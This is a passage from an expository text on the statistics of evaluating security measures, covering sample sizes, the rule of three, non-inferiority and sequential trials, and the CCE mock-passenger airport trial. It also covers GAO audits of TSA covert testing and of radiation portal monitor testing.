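Here m is the number of cases per cluster. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* attributes this formula to Donner, Birkett and Buck, and notes that it assumes clusters of equal size. If sizes vary a lot, a cautious planner can use the largest size as m.

With 20 tests per officer and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. A trial of new training that would need 79 independent tests per group therefore needs about 154, which takes eight officers per group. With only 5 tests per officer, the design effect is 1.2, and each group needs 95 tests but 19 officers. The better design depends on whether tests or officers are scarcer. Using more officers also makes it less likely that one exceptional person will determine the result.

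When a trial assigns whole airports to groups, even a tiny correlation between passengers at the same airport matters. Suppose the ICC is 0.001 and the trial needs 23,500 independent passengers per group. With 5,000 passengers from each airport, the design effect is about 6, so each group needs 29 airports. Collecting ten times as many passengers from each airport lowers that only to 24, because one airport can never count for more than 1/ICC independent passengers, in this case 1,000, however many it contributes.

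The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) is hard to guess, so researchers usually take it from earlier trials. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values lie between 0 and 0.20. At an ICC of 0.20, a trial with clusters of 20 would need 4.8 times the sample of an individually randomised trial, compared with 1.95 times at an ICC of 0.05. Randomising passengers within each officer's queue mostly avoids this increase, since the officer's skill affects both groups.

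### What zero failures prove

Agencies sometimes test a single policy with no comparison group and report that it never failed. The chance of this depends on the true failure rate. If a checkpoint misses a share p of planted weapons, the probability that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

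(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting the statistician James Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

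The undercover teams at US airports in 2015 reportedly ran 70 tests, and the screeners failed 67. If the screeners had passed all 70, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate would still have been about 4.3%, or one weapon missed in every 23. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 tests without a failure.

An agency can also use the calculation to plan how many tests to run. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper limit on the miss rate after n tests without a miss as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). To show with 95% confidence that a checkpoint misses fewer than 1% of weapons, the agency needs 299 tests without a miss. One miss in those tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

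The upper limit is pessimistic. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which gives 0.6% for 70 tests. They apply it to a hospital where the estimated risk of a serious feeding-tube error was 2 in 500, or 0.4%. After the hospital changed its procedure, it had no known complications in 125 insertions, so the estimate fell to 0.32%, which they read as a sign of reduced risk. But if the risk had stayed at 0.4%, the hospital would still have had about a 61% chance of 125 insertions without an error. The upper limit is more useful for security, where overconfidence is the main danger.

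The n in the rule is the number of attempts, not the number of days or passengers without an incident. If three attackers tried to get through in ten years and all three failed, the exact upper limit on their chance of success is 63%.

The rule also fails when tests resemble one another. Suppose testers try 60 ways of hiding a weapon 50 times each, for 3,000 tests in total, and each method either always works or always fails. They then have only 60 independent results, so the limit is 5% instead of 0.1%. The 5% limit also assumes that the 60 methods are a random sample of those an attacker might use, but testers usually choose methods they have already thought of.

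A determined attacker doesn't choose a method at random either. If a checkpoint catches every weapon except those hidden in one particular way, and that way makes up one in 2,000 of the methods that testers draw from, there is a 22% chance that 3,000 randomly drawn tests will never include it. An attacker who discovers the method will get through every time, although the average failure rate is only 0.05%. Someone who can retry without being caught doesn't need to discover it. At a failure rate of 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

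### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

A small trial can make an ineffective policy look safe or an effective one look useless. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Statistics notes*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients when a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. If the difference worth detecting was real, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result. A test at the 5% level produces a significant result about that often when there is no difference, so the trial could hardly distinguish the two possibilities. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

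According to Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, around half of scientific papers wrongly report a non-significant result as showing no effect. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing the confidence interval with the smallest effect worth having, as in the airport's plan for the two questions.

Several inconclusive trials can be informative when combined. Altman and Bland give the example of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only 5 found a significant benefit, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Airports that can run only small trials should therefore agree on the same outcome and procedures, so that someone can combine the results later.

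### Showing that a cheaper policy is no worse

An agency often wants to replace a measure with one that is cheaper or faster and equally safe. If it runs an ordinary trial and treats "no significant difference" as success, a worse measure is more likely to pass when the agency collects less data. Suppose a new scanner catches 60% of planted weapons and the old one catches 80%. With 20 tests of each, the agency would fail to detect this large drop about 70% of the time.

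A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new policy is worse than the old one by at least a fixed margin, whereas an ordinary test of whether one policy is better starts from the assumption that the two are equal. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) explains that the non-inferiority assumption can be rejected only if the lower end of the confidence interval lies above the margin. An equivalence test also rules out the possibility that the new policy is much better, which a security agency rarely needs to do.

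Suppose an airport will accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points in the hit rate in exchange for shorter queues.

| 95% interval for the new hit rate minus the old | Is the new scanner better? | Is it no more than 5 points worse? |
|---|---|---|
| +1 to +9 points | Yes | Yes |
| −3 to +4 | Not shown | Yes |
| −12 to +10 | Not shown | Not shown |
| −4 to −1 | No, slightly worse | Yes |
| −11 to −2 | No, worse | Not shown |

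In the last row, an official could truthfully call the non-inferiority result "inconclusive" even though the new scanner is clearly worse. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials* describes a trial comparing antibiotics with surgery for appendicitis, in which a one-sided interval concealed a difference of 27 percentage points in favour of surgery. An agency should therefore report both ends of the interval.

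Narrow margins require large trials. If both scanners really catch 80% of weapons, the sample size formula works with the margin in place of p₁ − p₂. For 80% power, a margin of 5 points requires about 1,000 tests per scanner, and a margin of 10 points requires about 250.

The margin also has to be smaller than the benefit of the existing measure, or a useless replacement could pass. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* advises setting the margin below the lower confidence limit for the benefit of the standard treatment over a placebo. This would have been impossible for SPOT, because nobody knew whether it had any benefit. Repeated replacements are risky too. If four in a row each passed but were 5 points worse than the measure they replaced, a hit rate of 80% would fall to 60%.

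Careless work is especially dangerous in non-inferiority trials. If staff mix up the scanners or record results in the wrong column, the two groups look more alike, which makes success harder to show in an ordinary trial but easier in a non-inferiority trial.

### Adding cases or sites midway

A trial may turn out to be too small because finds are rarer than expected. The airport can safely extend it if the staff who decide see only the total number of finds across both groups. The total shows how rare finds are but not which group is ahead, so using it has almost no effect on the risk of a false positive.

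Extending a trial because the comparison looks disappointing gives an ineffective policy a second chance to appear effective by luck. *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials* (Graf, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) found that changing the sample size midway can produce too many false positives if researchers analyse the final data as though nothing had changed. The problem can be much worse if they also change the ratio of policy cases to control cases.

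Extending a trial because the results look good is safer, since more data will tend to shrink an early lead that is due to luck. *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size* reports that increasing the sample size doesn't raise the false positive rate if the trial already has at least a 50% chance of success, assuming the trend so far is real. It also shows that a looser condition is enough.

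Adding sites raises a separate problem because new airports may have different passengers. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* warns that standard corrections may fail if the population shifts during a trial. Each new site should use the same random assignment and ratio between groups as the others, to avoid the different mixes of airports that late additions produced in the SPOT study.

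A sequential design fixes a stricter threshold for each planned check, so that researchers can stop early without raising the overall false positive rate. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* describes two standard versions. Stuart Pocock's uses the same threshold every time, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's is very strict at first and then relaxes. For five evenly spaced checks and an overall false positive rate of 5%, a result has to have a p-value below these thresholds:

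| Check | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's version is more likely to stop a trial early if the policy has a large effect, but it requires a larger sample if the trial runs to the end. In the airport example, the maximum rises from 23,500 passengers per group to about 28,900. With the O'Brien-Fleming thresholds, it rises only to about 24,200. The O'Brien-Fleming version suits most security trials better, because a few lucky finds in the first weeks are a poor reason to introduce a measure nationwide.

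Bayesian methods, which update the probability that a policy works as data come in, don't automatically prevent the extra false positives caused by repeated checks. In the simulations in *Adaptive designs in critical care trials*, the sequential designs kept to the planned error rate, but a rule based on the probability that the treatment worked produced too many false positives when researchers checked the data more than once.

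Tests of a single policy need a stopping rule too. An agency that wants 299 passes in a row could restart the count after every miss and eventually succeed with almost any checkpoint. If it repairs a fault after a miss, it can reasonably start a new count, but it should also report the earlier tests and what it changed.

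## Can planted test cases stand in for real attackers?

Testers can send 79 dummy weapons through a checkpoint in a few weeks, while an airport might wait decades for 79 real attackers. Testers also know which bags hold the weapons, so they can count every miss, whereas nobody counts the real smugglers who get through. But researchers have to assume that officers would do about as well against a real attacker as they do in the test.

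Testers also need harmless cases to measure false alarms. In a UK government trial of body scanners, trained operators judged recorded images of test subjects with and without hidden handguns, knives and simulated explosives.

### Lying to airport security for £60

The psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando used mock passengers to test an alternative to looking for nervous behaviour. In their method, Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE), a security agent starts a friendly conversation, gets the passenger to commit to some details, and then asks about something the passenger ought to know if the story is true. The agent might ask a man who says he studied at Oxford how to get from the railway station to the university. The agent repeats this cycle three times on different topics before deciding whether to flag the passenger for further checks.

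They compared it with the interview that US rules require for passengers flying to the United States on American airlines. Agents ask everyone the same questions, mostly about luggage, and look for signs such as sweating or agitation.

According to Science News' *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*, the researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 agents at large European airports to two weeks of training in CCE, while the other 83 carried on as before. Over eight months, 204 mock passengers joined the queues for long-haul flights, about one for every 1,000 genuine passengers. They included acting students and undercover detectives, according to the University of Wolverhampton's *New airport security screening method more than 20 times as successful* (2014). Each had a valid ticket and a week to research a false background, such as that of a telecommunications engineer on his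 way to an amateur fencing competition in Chicago. The mock passengers received £60 each, and another £60 if they got through.

In *Finding a needle in a haystack* (2015), Ormerod and Dando reported that agents using CCE detected 66% of the mock passengers, while agents using the standard interview detected less than 5%.

CCE doesn't seem to have caught more liars simply by flagging more people. Science News reports that agents flagged a fraction of 1% of genuine passengers with either method, about the same as in the six months before the trial. Nobody knows how many of those passengers were lying, so this is only an approximate false alarm rate. "A fraction of 1%" is also vague. Mock passengers would make up about 40% of the people CCE flagged if it flagged 0.1% of genuine passengers, but only about 7% if it flagged 0.9%. If one passenger in ten million were an attacker, even a 0.1% rate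 would mean flagging about 15,000 innocent people for each attacker caught.

Agents using the standard interview flagged liars several times as often as other passengers, but they still missed at least 95% of the liars.

### Blinding, dropouts and missing details

The researchers called the trial double-blind. Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014) reports that the agents did not know about the mock passengers. This matters because an agent who expects actors will probably question people harder. Some agents may have guessed over the eight months. When agents caught a mock passenger, they flagged him in a computer system for questioning at the gate, but he left the airport instead of going there.

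The agents knew which interview they were conducting, and only the CCE group had received two weeks of training and attention, so the trial can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the training. Retraining the control group in the standard method for two weeks would have made this possible, although enthusiasm alone seems unlikely to have raised detection from 5% to 66%.

Two of the 79 trainees failed the course, and only the other 77 used CCE. Dropping staff after randomisation can make a new policy look more effective than it is, because the control group keeps its weakest members. It hardly matters here, because the detection rate would still have been about 64% if the two had interviewed their share of mock passengers and caught none.

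Accounts of the trial disagree on where and when it took place. Science News reports seven airports in 2013, the University of Wolverhampton lists eight airports, and the researchers' slides from a 2015 workshop, also titled *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, give results for January and June 2012. The number of mock passengers who faced each method is also unclear. Science News reports that the standard interview caught only 10, which is 4.9% if all 204 faced it and about 10% if half did. CCE did far better than either rate. The lower rate is probably right, because the slides mention 200 participants per method and Dando (2014), in *A new way to spot danger at airports*, writes that the mock passengers went through both procedures.

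The University of Wolverhampton also reported that detection with CCE rose from 60% in the first month to 72% in the sixth, while detection with the standard interview fell from 6% to zero. These trends are weak evidence because, with 204 attempts per method spread evenly over eight months, each method had only about 25 attempts a month. An interview that has a constant 5% chance of catching each liar would catch none in more than a quarter of such months. The University of Westminster's *Making airports safer and kinder* now gives 72% as the result of the whole trial, although this matches the earlier figure for the sixth month alone.

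### What paid volunteers can't imitate

Mark Frank, a psychologist at the University at Buffalo, told Science News that the mock passengers knew they were in no danger of arrest or public shame. They may therefore have shown fewer signs of fear than a real attacker would, which puts an interview based on spotting fear at a disadvantage. The mock passengers also had only a week to learn their stories, and someone who has prepared for months would probably answer CCE's unexpected questions better. Both differences favour CCE in the trial, so its advantage in real use is likely to be smaller.

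The volunteers' task matters even more than their motivation. They lied about who they were, and CCE tests whether people are who they claim to be. An attacker who travels under her own name, really did study at Oxford and is visiting her sister can answer nearly every question truthfully. A courier who doesn't know what is in his suitcase isn't lying. The trial is good evidence that CCE detects poorly rehearsed false backgrounds, which would be useful against some criminals, but it did not measure how well CCE detects people with bombs.

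The researchers also had a financial interest in the method. In their slides, they say they market it through a company, Controlled Cognitive Engagement Ltd, and invite the TSA to take an interest because CCE can raise detection "from 5% to 70%". A commercial interest doesn't make a result false, and government bodies in Britain, the EU and the US funded the work. But the people who invented CCE also trained the agents, recruited the liars and wrote their cover stories, so they made many small decisions that could have favoured the method even if they were honest.

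Their later studies measured other things. *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening* (Dando and Ormerod, 2020) reported a survey of 120 genuine passengers at Heathrow, taken during the field trial. Passengers rated CCE as more enjoyable than the standard interview, at 4.5 against 3.1 out of 5, but their ratings of how acceptable the two were did not differ significantly. Agents using CCE asked about 10 questions instead of 27, and passengers spoke about 200 words instead of 26. *Noncoercive Human Intelligence Gathering* (Dando and Ormerod, 2019) adapted CCE for gathering intelligence and tested it in a series of experiments. Three times as many participants revealed the target information as with a comparable method, according to the University of Westminster's *Ethical alternatives to torture can be effective, study finds* (2020).

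No independent team seems to have published a replication of the airport trial, and experts disagreed at the time about whether airports should wait for one. Judee Burgoon, who studies deception at the University of Arizona, told Inside Science that nothing should be introduced "without more validation". Tim Levine of Korea University thought airports should start at once and keep monitoring the results, since CCE would do no harm as long as it didn't flag more honest passengers. Levine's position is reasonable for an interview that takes about three minutes, as the old one did. It would be harder to defend if airports put passengers who satisfied the agents through less invasive security, an option Dando and Ormerod suggested in 2020.

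### What 67 failures in 70 tests can show

In 2015, undercover teams reportedly got mock explosives and weapons past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Carrying these items made them closer to real attackers in one respect. Security agencies call such teams red teams, a term AI companies have adopted for people who try to defeat their safeguards.

If the tests were independent and typical of such attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 1% to 12%. That is low enough to reject any claim that checkpoints reliably stopped this kind of attempt, even though the tests had no comparator.

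One year's detection rate can't show whether screeners had got worse, whether new scanners would help, or whether another country would have done better on the same tests. A higher rate the following year wouldn't prove that screening had improved, since the next team of testers might be less skilled or use easier hiding places. To test a new procedure, researchers should have the same team carry the same items through old and new lanes in random order. By the formula for comparing two proportions, finding a rise in the detection rate from 4% to 14% with 80% power would take about 125 tests of each procedure.

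### How the TSA chose and recorded its tests

Covert tests can go wrong before anyone calculates a detection rate. In 2019, GAO examined the TSA's covert testing and found that the two offices responsible for it worked to very different standards.

An office called Inspection tests the whole screening system, including equipment and procedures. Before 2016, some of its testers kept returning to the same airports, where officers might recognise them. Its new rules require a minimum interval between visits. A computer tool picks airports at random from different regions and size groups. Specialists hide each item the same way in every test. The office tells the airport's security director about the tests only just before they begin. It tests several checkpoints at once and then leaves, because officers warn their colleagues and there is no reliable way to stop them.

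Inspection also decides in advance which tests to exclude, such as those where the officer has faced the same item before. It ran 280 tests at larger airports for one type of explosive device in hand luggage, which is enough to estimate the detection rate to within about 6 percentage points if the tests are independent. GAO judged the two reports completed under the new process to be of good quality.

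The other office, Security Operations, tests whether officers follow procedures. Local TSA staff run most of these tests with testers recruited nearby, an arrangement that had produced better results than an outside contractor could reproduce. Local managers have an incentive to be lenient. US law bars a screener who fails a test from doing that task until retrained, so a manager who runs a realistic test may lose staff at a busy checkpoint.

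The TSA responded by having headquarters teams repeat some of the local tests. If both groups use the same scenario and rules, they should get similar detection rates, and a large gap suggests a problem with the local tests. GAO compared the rates using about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. The results for checked baggage were consistently close enough to meet the TSA's standard, but those for passenger checkpoints were not. This may be because officers who screen checked bags don't usually see who brought them, so they can't recognise a tester.

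In 2018 the TSA began to judge airport security directors partly on whether the rates from local and headquarters tests agreed. This gives directors a reason to make local tests more realistic. It also gives a director who knows the headquarters rate a reason to adjust the local rate to match, so directors should not see the headquarters rate until they have reported their own.

GAO also criticised the choice of scenarios. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 attacks that someone could carry out through PreCheck, the fast lanes where approved passengers keep their shoes on and leave laptops in their bags. Of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations tested in 2017, only one involved a PreCheck lane. Officials said they chose scenarios mainly by professional judgement about which procedures officers tended to get wrong, and wanted to cover the full range of procedures. This is a sensible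 way to find out what training officers need, but the average detection rate, even over 12,000 tests, is weak evidence of how well screening would detect the attacks the TSA considered most likely.

Better records can make a failed test more useful. Since 2016, TSA testers have recorded which task went wrong, at which step, and why. An officer who never looked at the X-ray image needs a different remedy from one who looked but missed the test item. GAO recommended clearer guidance on identifying these causes, because testers could otherwise explain the same failure differently.

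The TSA was slow to act on its test results. Inspection had submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, but by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none. It sometimes took up to seven months to choose an office to start work. GAO had already reported in 2008 that the TSA could make fuller use of its tests from 2002 to 2007. After the 2019 audit, the department added deadlines to the process, according to GAO. Agencies should also repeat the original test after a repair to check whether the repair worked.

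### Rare targets are easier to miss

Researchers like to plant many test cases because each one provides information about the hit rate. But people can miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common than when they are rare. In Live Science's *Airport Security Unlikely to Spot Hard-to-Find Weapons*, the cognitive scientist Jeremy Wolfe summarised this low-prevalence effect as "Rare stuff gets missed." In a laboratory search task that he and two colleagues reported in 2005, the miss rate rose from about 7% to about 30% when the share of images with a target fell from half to one in a hundred. A trial in which half of the bags contain weapons could therefore understate the miss rate in routine work by a factor of four.

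*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports the same effect in an experiment with X-ray screeners. The main explanation is that people who rarely find anything demand stronger evidence before they report a target. They raise fewer false alarms but miss more threats, even if their ability to tell a gun from a hairdryer hasn't changed.

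Signal detection theory separates this ability from the willingness to say "yes". For X-ray searches, several studies that Buser cites support a relationship of roughly this form:

z(hit rate) = a + 0.6 × z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. The number a reflects the screener's ability, and is about 1.79 for a screener who catches 90% of weapons and wrongly flags 20% of harmless bags. If weapons become rare and she starts to flag only 2% of harmless bags, the formula predicts that her hit rate will fall to about 71%, even though her ability hasn't changed. A trial should therefore report both rates, because a change in one, seen without the other, could reflect a change in either ability or caution.

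The effect can lead an airport to choose the wrong policy. Suppose human screeners catch 93% of weapons when half of the bags contain one, but 70% in routine work, while an automatic alarm catches 80% in both. If half of the bags in the trial contain weapons, the humans will score higher and the airport will choose them, although the alarm would catch more weapons in routine work. Avoiding this error requires planting weapons in a smaller share of bags, which makes the trial longer. At one weapon per 100 bags, a trial with 300 planted weapons needs 30,000 bags.

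The CCE trial did well to keep targets rare, with one mock passenger per 1,000 genuine ones. Covert tests usually do the same, until officers learn that testers are on site.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports can test screeners without sending anyone through the checkpoint with a weapon. Threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. According to Buser, airports typically do this with about 1% to 4% of images, partly to collect data and partly to keep screeners alert by making targets less rare. Because the inserted images are meant to keep screeners alert, the measured hit rate applies to checkpoints that use the system, and screeners at other checkpoints might miss more.

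Buser analysed a large set of these data from a European airport and concluded that each screener needs to see about 100 inserted images for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that roughly 70% of the variation in screeners' scores reflects real differences between them and the rest is chance. If 2% of bags contain an inserted image, a screener has to inspect about 5,000 bags to reach 100. Even then, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A manager can use such scores to identify someone who is struggling, but not to rank two screeners who scored 78% and 82%.

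Averages over many screeners are much more precise, but they can still be wrong. Buser cites a finding by Riz à Porta and colleagues that a third of the inserted images look unrealistic, so screeners may spot the editing rather than the weapon. If a screener catches every unrealistic image but only 70% of the realistic ones, she will score 80%, even though she would catch only 70% of real weapons.

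Buser also checked whether screeners' scores predicted their results in covert tests with real objects, and concluded that the scores can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect threats. But covert tests have weaknesses of their own. The inserted images also test only the person looking at the screen, not whether a colleague would find the weapon when searching the bag or whether the scanner would have produced a clear image of it. A screener could score 100% by rejecting every bag, so the airport has to report the share of bags rejected alongside the hit rate.

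Within these limits, the data are useful for comparing ways of organising the work. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time. In a four-month field study, Buser and colleagues let screeners in a remote room work for up to 60 minutes. Their hit rate fell over time only when images came quickly. This is a reason to consider somewhat longer sessions. However, screeners differed in how long they worked, and those who tired easily may have stopped early.

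### When a test set goes stale

A fixed set of test cases becomes less informative with use. Officers learn which bags the testers usually carry, and a manufacturer that knows the test items can tune its scanner to them. Detection rates then rise even if real weapons are no easier to find.

Attackers also learn. *Increasing the deterrence of airport security checks by managing expectations through communication* describes the common argument that unpredictable checks make it harder for observers and insiders to find and exploit gaps. Anyone can prepare for the standard airport interview by flying once, and Dando and Ormerod watched frequent flyers answer the questions before the agent had finished asking them.

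Fresh test cases help, but if the airport replaces the whole set every year and detection falls from 80% to 60%, officers may have got worse or the new cases may be harder. A better method is to prepare 80 cases at the start and randomly divide them into two sets of 40, so that the two sets are about equally hard. The airport uses the first set this year and both sets next year.

| | First year | Second year |
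|---|---|---|
| First set | 60% | 85% |
| Second set | Held back | 62% |

In this invented example, officers have learned to recognise the first set but have hardly improved at finding anything else. Reporting only the 85% would make the year's training look very successful. Researchers can also compare familiar and unfamiliar cases in a single session. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports an experiment in which 31 certified screeners searched for both items they knew from training and new ones.

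Even new test cases can't represent methods that attackers haven't invented yet, so some tests should let the testers adapt. A team that fails can study what gave it away, change its approach and try again, and the researchers can report what share of teams get through by the first, second and fifth attempt. This matters most where attackers can fail and try again, as when someone posts drugs in many small parcels and learns from each one that is caught. It matters less at a checkpoint, where someone caught with a bomb won't get another try.

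Inside Science reports that some mock passengers in the CCE trial made several attempts and agents kept catching them. This suggests the method doesn't fail as soon as people have experienced it. A harder test would give the volunteers the agents' training manual between attempts and pay them well for finding a way through.

The testers should also record how much effort each attempt took, including time, money, skill and inside knowledge. Suppose a trial produces these results:

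| What the testers had | Attempts | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| One afternoon and public information | 100 | 90 |
| A week of preparation and a rehearsal | 100 | 65 |
| A month and the officers' training manual | 100 | 25 |

The overall detection rate is 60%, but that number depends on the mix of testers the researchers sent. The separate rows are more useful. The first is relevant to an agency worried about opportunistic thieves, and the last to one worried about a foreign intelligence service. If a new procedure raises the time needed for a successful attempt from an afternoon to a month, it may stop many offenders who aren't willing to spend that long, even though the most determined testers still get through. A trial that records only whether officers caught each tester would miss that benefit.

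## What have government auditors found in tests of other security measures?

In tests of machines that scan cargo for nuclear material, GAO found that the makers knew the test cases in advance, which can make a machine look better than it is. In another case, the TSA had tested every part of a new screening process but never the process as a whole.

### A detector that could identify uranium

Vehicles and shipping containers entering the United States pass through large radiation detectors called portal monitors. The older type detects radiation but can't identify its source, so bananas, cat litter and granite tiles can set it off. At the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, harmless cargo set off up to about 600 alarms a day. After an alarm, customs officers send the vehicle through a second monitor and use a handheld device to identify the material.

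The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, part of DHS, wanted to replace many of these monitors with advanced spectroscopic portals, which would detect radiation and identify its source. GAO estimated that each new monitor would cost about $822,000 over its lifetime, compared with $308,000 for an old one. Congress barred full-scale purchases until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the new monitors would bring a "significant increase in operational effectiveness".

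The detection office based its 2006 cost-benefit analysis on assumptions about how well the monitors would perform instead of test results. The tests meant to support certification took place in the Nevada desert in February and March 2007.

### Practice on the test materials

Two GAO officials, Aloise and Rhodes (2007), told Congress in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* that the detection office held "dry runs" and "dress rehearsals" before the formal tests. Contractors recorded the radiation from the test materials and adjusted their software to identify those materials. Almost all of the materials and most of the combinations in the formal tests had been used in the practice runs.

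Suppose the formal test has 20 loads, and the contractors have practised on 18 of them. After the adjustments, the monitor identifies 95% of familiar loads but only 60% of unfamiliar ones. Its test score will be about 92%, but at a port, where smugglers use loads the contractors have never seen, it will identify about 60%. Machine-learning researchers call this mistake "training on the test set".

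Some practice was legitimate, because a machine that identifies uranium by its radiation has to store a record of that radiation, and engineers need real uranium to make one. But smugglers can hide uranium in many ways, and the contractors had practised on most of the combinations in the test. The office could have let them practise on some combinations and kept others secret for the formal test.

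The office ran extra "special tests" with 12 new combinations, which it described as blind because neither its testing officials nor the contractors knew what was in them. Aloise and Rhodes objected that staff also used some of the nuclear materials to calibrate the monitors every day. The office also had not asked the government's measurement experts how many runs it needed, although it had for the formal tests.

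### Weak disguises and a handicapped comparator

A smuggler can mask uranium by packing it with harmless radioactive goods, or shield it with a material that absorbs radiation, such as lead. National laboratory officials warned in November 2006 that the masking materials in the test plan emitted too little radiation. The detection office replied that the materials matched the average emissions of cargo at a New York terminal. The average is a poor standard for a security test, because smugglers can choose cargo that emits far more.

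The office also said it couldn't get stronger materials in time for the certification deadline of 26 June 2007. It told GAO that the masking materials were not meant to show the limits of the new monitors, although its own plan for the special tests included measuring "capabilities and limitations" as an aim of the Nevada tests.

The comparison with existing equipment was unfair too. When a handheld device gives an unclear reading, customs officers have to send the data to specialists for advice. The Nevada tests left out this step, which probably made the existing system look worse than it was.

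Aloise and Rhodes concluded that the results could not support a decision on full-scale production. In response, the office planned computer simulations of stronger masking materials, and the Secretary appointed an independent panel to review the tests. In August 2007, a senior DHS official recommended delaying certification by two months.

### What the 2008 report left out

Phase 3 of the 2007 testing used only a few runs per scenario to find out where the new monitors needed work. The detection office had told GAO that it would not use these results to support certification. In September 2008, GAO reviewed the Phase 3 report in another audit titled *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* and found that the report did not fully disclose the limitations of the results. The main problem was that the report compared detection systems using very few runs.

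For example, suppose a new monitor detects a source in five runs out of five and an old one in three out of five. If the two monitors were equally good, two misses in ten runs would both be the old monitor's 22% of the time. A reader who sees only "100% against 60%" can't tell how little evidence there is.

GAO recommended that DHS use the results only to identify areas for improvement, and DHS did so. The office's report on the next round of tests, in March 2009, had a section on their limitations.

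### The better tests of 2008

GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) describes a much more rigorous round of tests. The plan excluded contractors from running the tests, and there were no practice runs with the threat objects. Customs officers operated the handheld devices and followed their normal procedure as closely as they could. The officers couldn't get live advice from specialists, so the testers counted a request for help as a correct decision when a threat was present.

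The new monitors also had to pass each stage before moving to the next. A monitor could not advance if it had a critical or severe fault, or more than 10 problems that needed a workaround. The detection office first rated how serious each problem was, but the customs agency, which would have to use the machines, made the final decision. This is a good arrangement because an office developing a machine has an incentive to call a serious fault minor.

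DHS had also set the criteria for success in July 2008. For the first inspection, the new monitors had to send at least 80% fewer harmless loads for further checks than the old ones did, and they had to be better at detecting highly enriched uranium. The second requirement was weaker than it sounds because it compared the monitors using the light shielding specified in government guidance. That level was chosen because the old monitors couldn't detect certain materials through anything heavier, and it was not based on a study of how much shielding a smuggler could use.

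The preliminary results for these materials show why it was useful to test more than one level:

| Shielding | Old monitors | New monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly below the guidance level | Often detected the material | Often detected the material |
| About the guidance level | Did worse | Did better |
| Slightly above the guidance level | Had difficulty | Had difficulty |
| Moderate or heavy | Not tested, beyond their ability | Not tested, beyond their ability |

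Testing only at the guidance level would have made the new monitors look clearly superior. Tests at the other levels showed that their main advantage was within a narrow range of shielding, which a smuggler could exceed by adding a little more.

DHS called this comparison misleading because it left out the second inspection, where the new monitors would replace handheld devices. The new monitors did identify masked threats better than the handheld devices. But a load that doesn't set off an alarm at the first monitor normally never reaches the second inspection, so better equipment there can't catch threats that the first monitor misses.

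The tests still had gaps. The testers tried masking and shielding separately, although a smuggler might well use both at once. They used weapons-grade plutonium but not reactor-grade plutonium, which has a different composition. The tests may also have understated what the old monitors could do, because the office had not finished improving their software. DHS replied that experts believed most of the possible improvement had already happened. GAO answered that this was a judgement rather than a test result, and that even a small improvement mattered because the new monitors had to be only slightly better than the old ones.

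### False alarms and a silent shutdown

When customs officers first used the new monitors on real cargo in early 2009, the monitors flagged more vehicles for a second inspection than the old ones did, and the customs agency stopped the trial after two weeks. DHS thought routine adjustments to the alarm thresholds should solve the problem.

By July 2009, DHS seemed to have been partly right. Aloise (2009) told Congress in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* that the monitors now reduced referrals by about 69%, still short of the required 80%. A port with 600 innocent alarms a day would be left with about 186, rather than the 120 allowed by the requirement.

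But the monitors also raised too many false alarms for certain high-risk nuclear materials. These materials are rarely part of legitimate cargo, so each alarm forces officers to take extra precautions, and after repeated false alarms they might ignore a real one. The office responded by making the monitors less sensitive to these materials, which put at risk the small advantage in detection that the new monitors had shown in Nevada. Polygraph examiners face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections when they decide how suspicious a chart has to look.

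The office checked the change with a vendor's computer simulation and said the modified monitors would still do better than the old ones. The Nevada results no longer described the monitors the government might buy, but at the time the office had no plans to test them again on real nuclear material.
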